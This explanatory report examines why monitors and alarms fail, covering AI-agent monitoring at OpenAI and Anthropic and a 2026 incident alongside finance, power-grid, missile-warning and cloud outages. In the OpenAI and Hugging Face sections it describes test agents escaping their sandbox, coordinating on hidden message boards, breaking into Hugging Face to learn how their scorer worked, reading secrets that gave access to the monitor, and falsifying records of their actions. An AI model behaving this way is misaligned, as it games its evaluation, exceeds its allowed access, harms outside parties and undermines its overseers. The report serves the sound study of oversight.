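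OpenAI monitors for a different danger, misbehavior by the agents that write code for the company. When OpenAI described the system, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most powerful models, and it read everything an agent had read, written and done. It caught agents encoding commands to evade monitors, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not detected any deliberate sabotage.

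Half an hour is quick for a human review, but an agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions in that time. The 0.1% of traffic that monitoring did not cover came mostly from custom or local setups, and it could matter disproportionately if agents there have unusual access.

Critics also objected that a model that had started to scheme might not report a copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher replied that the company checks each run several times with different models, including older ones, and that the misbehaviour seen so far came mostly from agents too eager to finish a task. Using different models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. OpenAI has changed its monitoring since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

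### Can companies monitor agents at scale?

That same month, Srikumar and Nguyen argued in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026) that regulators and safety experts are counting on monitoring systems that don't yet exist in mature form. They consider a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Recording every action and reasoning step would cost too much, and the records would be scattered across companies that don't share them. Checking everything with AI would add to the cost. Flagged cases would still need human reviewers with enough expertise to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one. For comparison, they cite a 71% burnout rate among staff in security operations centres.

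The strongest evidence against Srikumar and Nguyen's claim is the monitoring that AI companies already do. OpenAI monitors nearly all of its internal coding traffic, and Anthropic's classifiers screen all traffic using about 1% more computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen themselves cite Anthropic's classifiers as a model for others to follow. Their claim is therefore too strong for the largest developers, at least on coverage and computing power.

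It holds up much better for the bank. A company that rents a model usually can't read its activations, so it can't use the kind of check that takes the least compute. Recognising a request for help with a biological weapon is also a narrower task than judging whether an agent treated a loan applicant fairly. Neither developer has shown that it can stop a harmful agent in time. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026. A monitor that brought in a person after 30 minutes would have shortened that leak but not prevented it.

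They recommend monitoring risky agents more closely than harmless ones and agreeing on a common format for records. Both proposals seem sensible. They also cite network security, where companies may record only one data packet in 1,000. Sampling at that rate works for faults that leave thousands of traces, but if an agent takes 50 harmful actions and the company records one action in 1,000 at random, the chance of recording any of the 50 is about 5%.

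Supporters of monitoring argue that companies should not rely on restricting what agents can do instead, because restrictions work only against failures somebody has predicted. Microsoft's record suggests that monitors partly share this limitation, since the most common reason for a missed incident was that nobody had built a monitor for it.

### Failures missing from the records

If monitors and users both miss a fault, it doesn't appear in any incident database, and the monitor's results look as good as if nothing had happened. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filter for biological risks did not run on conversations in which contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*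 explains that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of flagged messages.

For almost a year, then, the absence of alarms was not evidence that there had been no misuse. Anthropic later had an AI model search the stored conversations, and reviewers checked 62 that it had marked as high-risk, excluding those from official testers. They found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. This check was possible only because Anthropic had kept the full conversations.

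Public records leave out even more. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) notes that operators rarely disclose all their failures, and *Evaluation Blindness* includes only incidents with documented harm. Neither source can show how often monitors fail overall.

A company with two separate ways of finding faults can estimate how many it has missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose a monitor finds 80 faults and users report 50, including 40 that the monitor also found. The monitor found 80% of the faults that users reported. If it also found 80% of all faults, there were 100 in total. The monitor and the users together found 90, so about 10 went unnoticed.

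The estimate is too low if users tend to notice the same faults that monitors catch. Employees, for example, mostly notice conspicuous behaviour, which is also the easiest for a monitor to catch. OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, so this method would estimate that it missed nothing, even if it missed less conspicuous faults. Planting faults, as airports do with images of weapons, is a better test, but it measures only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

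## Cases in which alarms sounded and nothing stopped

A monitor can detect a fault in time and still fail to prevent harm if nobody acts on the alarm. Investigators have reconstructed in detail three cases in which the first warning came before the damage. A trading firm lost $460 million in 45 minutes, a bank mistakenly tried to sell $444 billion of shares, and an AI company's agents broke into another company's servers.

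### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, ran on eight servers. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven servers and missed the eighth, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

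The eighth server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so orders meant for the new software started the old function on that server instead. In 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares Power Peg had traded, and never retested the function. Without the count, Power Peg kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's order.

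The first warning came at 8:01 a.m. By the time the market opened 89 minutes later, an internal system had sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once the market opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

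The early minutes probably cost less than the average minute, because engineers looking for the fault later removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Stopping after five minutes would therefore probably have kept the loss to $50 million or less.

Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account that received the shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. On average, the unwanted positions grew by about $150 million a minute. Even at a tenth of that rate, the account would have passed its limit in about eight seconds, and an automatic stop could have acted then. The account also held shares from other sources, so staff could not quickly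 tell where the new ones came from.

Knight most clearly lacked a check on orders just before they reached the market. The SEC's order suggests comparing the orders that leave the router with those that enter it. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, a blocking monitor can reject the next order without any information about Power Peg. Another part of Knight's systems had recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. Knight's existing price check did not help because it did not apply to orders received before the opening, as these were.

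Nobody acted on the emails because nobody was responsible for reading them. Later, once the problem was obvious, the engineers had no written procedure for when to disconnect the router, so they looked for the cause while the router kept trading. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market, and had fixed only that specific problem. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

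### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

On a British public holiday, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a single order covering many companies. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, reconstructs what followed, in places to the second.

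The trader checked the value of the basket, but the price feed was down. The software used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Then a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader dismissed most of them with one click. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, the warning about the total value was at the bottom of the list. Because the price was missing, it showed only a message that the system could not find the total. A final window showed a total of $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

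| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:56 | The trader dismisses the warnings |
| 08:56:40 to 08:56:46 | The trading system produces 284 alerts, one for each unusually large order |
| About 09:01 | An index of European shares has fallen just over 4% from its previous close |
| 09:07 | The trader notices a wrong figure in another system |
| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the basket |
| 09:31 | A monitoring team emails the desk responsible for the alerts |
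| Four hours later | The team follows up, having had no reply |

The staff who normally watched for these alerts were on leave, and another desk, which usually monitored client orders, had taken over at 08:48. As prices fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why, although they could have found the cause in the 284 alerts displayed on their own monitoring system. The team that sent the email was supposed to provide a second check, but its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 notices it should have received about suspended orders.

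The alerts came within seconds, but Citigroup took almost 14 minutes to stop selling. By then it had sold $1.4 billion of shares, which led to a loss of $48 million.

Controls that needed no human decision worked much better. Hard limits, which a trader cannot override, and automatic suspensions held back all but about $25 billion of the $444 billion. The selling program also spread its orders over the whole day, which limited the damage as a rate limit would.

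A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but London had none. By 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion, less than a hundredth of the mistaken basket. Another control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far since the order. Staff had loosened its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

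Citigroup also had earlier evidence that staff could miss an important alert in a long list. In May 2018, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, an exchange rejected two matching orders, one to buy and one to sell. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but didn't see the alert about the sale until the auction had closed, which cost the bank $2.7 million. The monitoring system did not rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them in order.

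### OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran each agent in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat. Hundreds of these agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

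OpenAI gives the following sequence in a technical report published that August. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Monitoring systems raise an alert after the agents' activity makes an internal server unavailable |
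| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs to the server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents caused it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the test runs |
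| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |

Some employees had raised concerns before most of these alerts. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees told executives the models were not being properly monitored during tests. According to the Times, which saw the messages, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

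The alert of 27 June concerned agents searching the internal network for other systems to connect to. Responders correctly traced this to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. One possible explanation is that agents in a hacking test are expected to behave like hackers, so signs that would cause alarm elsewhere may look normal.

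Sabin (2026) points out in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that an internal team had seen the message board a month before the June alert. Yet OpenAI reports that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board or how much the agents' communication mattered.

In response to the alert of 5 July, OpenAI took the affected server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses it had found. But it then let agents return to the same kind of task, and they reached the internet again on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

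During the break-in, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that they did much of this within 13 hours. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test.

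On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. In that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool, and so began to gain access to the monitor. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in.

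### What independent investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

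The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, an average of nine a minute. A program could have counted them, though there were too many for people to read in time. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, so even a handful of messages would have broken a simple written rule. Recognising the messages would have been harder than writing the rule, because the agents kept finding new places to leave them.

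A monitor that relied on the agents' own records might also have failed. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained passages in which an agent had successfully falsified the record of its actions, though only in small experiments. OpenAI says that no falsification attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, or if the two organisations count falsification differently.

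METR's investigation cannot confirm OpenAI's account of the alerts. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, left out the company's response, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's text, although METR says nothing important to the conclusions was removed without a note.

The researchers also had to leave much of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the account of motives, which depends more on how the AI models interpreted long passages of reasoning.

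### How Hugging Face detected the attack

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the break-in with the help of a language model that separated real security signals from noise. Connections between those signals revealed the attack. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and says they did in hours what would usually take days.

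Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models over the internet, sending requests that contained real attack commands. The providers' safety filters could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from one carrying it out, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one.

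The filters had raised false alarms when delay was harmful. OpenAI had switched off the attacking agents' filters for the test.

The case is good evidence that AI can help detect an attack by AI agents, but detection came too late to prevent the theft of credentials and code. The attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that such signals had sometimes taken longer.

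### OpenAI's new monitoring rules

Chain-of-thought monitoring checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Before the incident, OpenAI used it mainly on agents that wrote code for the company. The hacking tests were research work and largely fell outside the programme. OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools.

OpenAI also expects the system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page them day or night. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

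The second limit requires on-call staff to justify continuing a test after an alert. On 27 June, they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, but it was real. However, the rule applies to staff whom the system has paged, and the June alert came from a different security tool. The rule's effect on a similar alert would depend on how seriously OpenAI classified that alert.

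On 19 July, the two limits would have required a pause by 13:03, an hour after the alert and more than an hour and a half before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. The same rule would be far too slow for some other steps in the attack. On 11 July, the first leak of confidential data came only three minutes after the agents uploaded a malicious file to Hugging Face. A monitor that waits for people would have had to catch the agents earlier, for instance when they reached the internet three days before.

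OpenAI says its present monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about cheating. But it is weak evidence that the system would catch the next incident, because OpenAI had already studied this one and used what it learned to get better at finding the same behaviour.

The statement also doesn't include a false-alarm rate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 runs, it would raise 200 false alarms, and reviewing each for half an hour would take staff 100 hours. At that rate, a page in July might have been one of many, and staff had already dismissed a genuine alert in June. A fairer test would fix the monitor's settings in advance, run it on tests with new planted violations and on ordinary runs, and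 count misses and false alarms.

OpenAI also repeated the hacking tests with the instructions and software from its public products. In these early experiments, attempts to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than a hundredth of their previous rate. This is somewhat better evidence than replaying old records, because the agents could react to the changed conditions. However, OpenAI designed the experiments after the incident to measure this behaviour.

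### Where Reuters and OpenAI differ

Reuters published an account in July, a month before OpenAI's technical report. The version in The Straits Times, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, says that OpenAI and Hugging Face first communicated about the attack on or around 20 July. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Reuters' sources may not have counted that enquiry, since OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents.

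The accounts also differ on how OpenAI discovered its role. Reuters' sources said staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, but Reuters could not establish why they were looking. OpenAI says an automatic alert started the investigation. Both accounts are right if an alert led staff to the logs. If Hugging Face's announcement prompted the search, less of the credit for the discovery would belong to OpenAI's monitoring.

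A single anonymous source also told Reuters that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. If true, this would be a serious failure. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the article contained "several inaccuracies" and did not respond when Reuters asked what they were.

In September, Reuters reported that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, had found earlier signs of trouble. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, he found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe Hugging Face's servers from 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. Its technical report describes an agent using an exposed credential to look for a file, but researchers who reviewed the new evidence said the probing seemed to go further than that.

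Two people also told Reuters that OpenAI learned of its agents' activity against RubyGems, a public store of software packages, only after an outside group found it. OpenAI's list of missed warnings may therefore be incomplete.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Knight Capital | Citigroup | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First automatic warning | Emails about the router | A window with 711 warnings | The network alert of 27 June |
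| Time from the warning to the first harm | 89 minutes | Under a minute | About 14 days |
| Why the warning stopped nothing | Nobody had the job of reading it | The trader could dismiss most of it with one click | On-call staff decided to continue |
| Time from the first harm to the stop | 45 minutes | 14 minutes | More than 8 days |

For OpenAI, the harm in the last column is the break-in at Hugging Face, and the stop is when OpenAI began to halt the test runs. The attack had largely died down by then. Many agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

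Faster detection would have helped little in any of these cases, because the time to act ran out while people were still deciding what to do, or before they had begun to decide. More people monitoring would not necessarily have helped either. Citigroup had two teams monitoring its trades, and the person who made the mistake found it before either team did.

Having the signal trigger a stop automatically would have worked best for the two trading firms, because they could express the danger as a number. OpenAI could not ban hacking in a hacking test, but it could have ended any run in which an agent reached the internet without permission. Stopping a test also does less immediate harm than disconnecting a broker whose customers are waiting to trade. Still, the executives' reported answer to the two employees suggests that OpenAI considered delay a serious problem.

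These cases cannot show how often people are right to ignore an alarm, because investigators choose cases that ended badly. If real faults are rare, stopping the system at every similar alert would usually have been unnecessary, even though ignoring one looks negligent after a disaster. The SEC's order does not include the number of similar emails Knight's staff received on ordinary days, so nobody can calculate from it how useful an alarm based on them would have been.

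The companies also influenced parts of the record. Knight and Citigroup both settled with their regulators, and most of what is known about OpenAI's handling of the alerts comes from OpenAI.

Some claims that a different control would have prevented the harm are stronger than others. A $4 billion limit would certainly have rejected a $444 billion basket, because the basket could not change in response. It is harder to be sure with agents, which can adapt. After OpenAI repaired its server in July, the agents found another way to the internet within two days, so an earlier repair might only have led them to look for another route sooner.

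## Cases in which the monitor itself failed

At Knight Capital, Citigroup and OpenAI, the alarms worked but people failed to act on them. In other cases, the monitor broke down, raised a false alarm, or damaged the system it should have protected. The consequences depend heavily on whether the system keeps running when its monitor breaks (a fail-open design) or stops (a fail-closed design). An electricity grid has to keep running without its alarm software, so its operators may not notice that the alarms have stopped. In a fail-closed design, a monitor failure can't go unnoticed, but every fault in the monitor causes an outage.

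### Alarms that stopped silently

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It started in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, whose operators had worked without alarms for almost two hours, mostly without knowing it. Their alarm program was part of a control system with four million lines of code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). Two of the system's processes could write to the same data at the same moment, a flaw called a race condition because the result depends on which process writes first. When this happened, it corrupted the data and left the alarm program stuck on a single event. New readings piled up until they overflowed the program's memory.

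| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 2:32 | A neighbouring company phones about a line that briefly cut out, and FirstEnergy's operator, who has no alarm for it, dismisses the report |
| 2:41 | The server that runs the alarm program fails, and a backup takes over |
| 2:54 | The backup fails |
| 3:05 | A high-voltage line touches a tree and shuts down |
| 3:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarm program stays frozen |
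| 3:32 and 3:41 | Two more lines touch trees and shut down |
| 3:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
| 4:06 | The loss of a fourth line sets off the wider collapse |

The backup server failed after 13 minutes because the system had moved every program to it unchanged, including the stalled alarm program. The backup would have helped if the main server's hardware had broken instead.

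Several clues pointed to the problem. While both servers were down, the operators' screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last reading. Each server failure sent an automatic page to the computer staff, who didn't tell the control room. After the restart, a diagnostic program showed every process running, so the staff thought they had fixed the problem.

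The alarm failure was not the main cause of the blackout. The three lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated load, and they failed because FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to them. In its final report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the industry body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, NERC, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. Working alarms would have alerted the operators when the first line was lost, an hour before the collapse. The operators might still have wasted that hour, since they also discounted several phone calls, but they discounted the calls largely because their own screens showed nothing wrong.

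The usual remedy for a silent failure is to make the program send heartbeats, as Azure's virtual machines do. A watchdog timer is a related device that the program must keep resetting. If the timer counts down to zero, it raises an alarm or restarts the program. If FirstEnergy's alarm program had sent a heartbeat every 30 seconds, and another program had raised an alarm after three missed beats, the operators would have known of the failure within 90 seconds. Instead, 88 minutes passed before one of them reported the problem to the computer staff.

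NERC's standard *TOP-010-1(i)* now requires grid operators to have a monitor that notifies them when their alarm software fails, and *IRO-018-1(i)* requires the same of the regional coordinators who oversee them. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) adds that this monitor must keep working when the alarm software stalls.

A heartbeat shows only that the component sending it is running. When FirstEnergy's alarms froze, its diagnostic program found nothing wrong, and a heartbeat sent by a separate part of the software could have continued too. Anthropic's filter for biological risks could have passed a heartbeat test throughout the year it skipped contractors' conversations, because it was running normally elsewhere. A more thorough test feeds an artificial fault into each channel and checks that an alarm reaches the right person.

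Detecting the failure also doesn't repair the monitor. FirstEnergy's staff considered a full restart of the control system, the only way to clear the fault. The operators decided against it because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left them with even fewer tools. An early warning would still have let them check the lines by hand and take the phone calls more seriously.

### A monitor on the network it watched

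On 4 October 2021 a routine maintenance command disconnected Meta's data centres from one another and from the internet. Meta had a program that checked such commands and should have blocked this one, but a bug let it through. Meta's services Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for more than six hours. Meta (2023) reports that its engineers could not reach any internal systems in that time, including the monitoring they needed to find the fault.

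The monitors failed again when the network came back. Tens of thousands of engineers wanted to check their systems, and thousands of disconnected systems came online at once. Some monitors received four to ten times their usual daily peak of requests, and monitoring worked poorly for several more hours.

Meta decided against the obvious remedy, which is to run the monitor on separate infrastructure. Moving all its monitoring to another company's computers would have cost too much. With a smaller copy, engineers would have had to guess in advance which data they would need, and to work with unfamiliar tools during an emergency. These are good reasons not to duplicate the tools engineers use to diagnose a fault. They apply much less to a basic alarm, because a few outside computers can test whether a website responds without copying any of Meta's data.

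Meta instead made its existing monitors sturdier. Each must still meet its performance targets after losing its largest region, a group of data centres, and Meta tests this about once a month by moving the monitor's work out of a region. In an overload, the monitors can also give priority to requests from people and cut the volume by more than half by dropping unimportant requests. However, the monthly test doesn't reproduce the 2021 outage that prompted it, in which Meta lost the connections between all its regions at once. Meta acknowledges that its method of keeping spare capacity would be too expensive as protection against the loss of several regions.

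Meta also built MonMon, a program that runs the more thorough kind of test. It inserts artificial data into the live monitoring systems and checks that the data can be found again, that an alert follows, and that the alert reaches the engineer on duty in time. No single team at Meta had regarded this whole chain as its job.

### False warnings of a missile attack

In June 1980 a signal much like a heartbeat caused two false warnings of a nuclear attack on the United States. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, collected data from satellites and radars and sent warnings to other command posts. It also sent them a constant stream of test messages to show that the lines were working. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the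 number of missiles would go. The equipment that assembled the messages contained a faulty chip, which cost 46 cents according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, falsely showed two missiles approaching. The number soon jumped to 200. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in a memo, *False Missile Alert* (1980), that in less than two minutes the command had ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screens showed 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off. The alert ended after 33 minutes.

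Missiles from a submarine might have arrived within minutes and destroyed the bombers on the ground, so the crews started their engines before anyone had confirmed the warning. Doing this on weak evidence made sense because starting an engine is easy to reverse. Launching an attack would have required many more steps, each controlled by senior officers and civilian leaders.

Duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. The reported numbers also followed no plausible pattern and differed between command posts. The false data entered only NORAD's outgoing messages, so it never appeared on NORAD's own screens, and the staff there had no display of what they were sending.

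After 3 June, NORAD added an automatic check to block such messages. On 6 June the fault recurred while engineers were trying to reproduce it. The check did not stop the messages, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US government's auditors, the GAO, attributes the false alerts partly to insufficient software checks on outgoing warnings.

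One later change gave the line test its own format, so a corrupted test message could no longer turn into an attack warning just because a few digits had changed. NORAD also installed a display of its outgoing messages.

Another remedy was to require a second, independent source before taking a drastic step. The satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine and the radars detect a solid object, so a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one should rarely cause a false reading in the other. After June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command usually had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

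Suppose two sources each give a false alarm once a month, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. A false alarm from one source overlaps with one from the other only if the two begin within ten minutes of each other. If they are independent, this happens about

12 × 12 × 20/525,600 = 0.0055 times a year

or once in 180 years, where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. But if each source catches 95% of real attacks, they both catch only about 90%. The second source also takes time. The radars would confirm a launch from a submarine minutes after the satellites detected it, when the missiles might already be close.

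Assessments differ on how close the false alerts came to causing disaster. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who served on the Armed Services Committee, concluded that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war, because people had recognised the error. GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. Both can be true, since the Soviet Union could have seen American bombers on alert and become alarmed, even if nobody intended to launch them.

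The officers had plenty of practice. In the 18 months to June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences, nearly seven a day, about sensor readings that proved harmless or adjustments to the sensors. They held another 147 to assess possible threats. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real alarm to be ignored. The changes did not remove this danger completely. False reports were still occurring in 1985, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

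### An update that crashed the machines it protected

CrowdStrike's security program, known as a sensor, watches computers for signs of attack. It runs in the core of the operating system, where malicious software can't easily switch it off but where a fault in the sensor can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 an update crashed more than 8 million Windows systems, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Many of them crashed repeatedly because the sensor loaded the update again at each restart.

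The update contained patterns for recognising attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the sensor expected 20 input fields and the update supplied 21. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it went past the end of its list into memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed.

The Hacker News (2024) reports that CrowdStrike's program for validating updates before release also expected 21 inputs. It therefore passed an update that the sensor could not handle. Earlier tests and updates had used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor had never needed to look up the missing value. The 19 July update was the first to use the field for a real comparison.

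CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines had already crashed, and staff had to repair large numbers of them by hand. About 99% of Windows sensors were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Harm to each computer took no longer than loading the file, so quick detection at headquarters could protect only the computers that had not yet received it.

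The remedy is to test a monitor's updates at least as strictly as any other software. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) lists a check on the number of fields, a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list, and more control for customers over when they receive updates. CrowdStrike now also releases updates in stages, which would very probably have stopped this fault from spreading widely, because affected machines crashed almost immediately.

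Staging is less effective against a fault that no current update triggers. The mismatch had gone unnoticed for months while earlier updates worked normally on customers' machines, and waiting longer would not have revealed it.

CrowdStrike could also make the sensor fail open, so that it discards an update it can't read and keeps using the previous one. The computer would then keep running, but without the newest protection. An attacker who could corrupt updates could also weaken the monitor unnoticed, so the sensor should report every update it discards.

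Testing the code helps only if the harm comes from a bug. China's market-wide circuit breaker worked as specified in 2016, but it may have sped up the fall in prices that it was supposed to halt.

### Automatic recovery that spread the fault

For nine hours on 15 January 1990, about half of the long-distance calls on AT&T's network in the United States failed. The network routed calls through 114 computers called switches. Each switch checked itself for faults and, when it found one, took a few seconds to restart. The other switches sent it no calls during the restart. When it began sending calls again, they updated their records to show that it was back.

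A month earlier AT&T had installed new software on the switches to speed up this recovery. If two messages from a recovering switch arrived within about a hundredth of a second of each other, a bug in the software could let the second message damage the receiving switch's data, because that switch was still updating its records. The receiving switch's self-check detected the damage and restarted the switch. Once it was back, its messages did the same to other switches.

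Each self-check correctly restarted its switch, just as each trading firm had good reason to pause its programs in May 2010. But on a busy network, one restart caused more than one other, so the failure spread. All the switches ran the same software, so none could stop it. Engineers ended the outage by reducing the number of messages between switches, so that two messages rarely arrived so close together.

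Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025 also began in a program that was meant to make the service more resilient. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on, became unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Programs find the database through DNS, the internet's address book. Amazon ran three copies of the program that kept the addresses up to date, so that the work could continue if one failed.

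1. One copy checked that its list of addresses was newer than the list in use, then began to install it, but ran unusually slowly.
2. A second copy installed a much newer list.
3. The slow copy, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the newer list with its old one.
4. The second copy began a clean-up that deleted very old lists, including the one that was now in use.
5. The database was left without any addresses, and the inconsistent records prevented all three copies from installing a new list.

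This was a race condition, as at FirstEnergy, and a single copy could not have caused it. Much as at Meta, the fault also disabled some of the tools that engineers needed for the repair. Amazon's engineers took almost an hour and a half to get those tools working. They restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure began.

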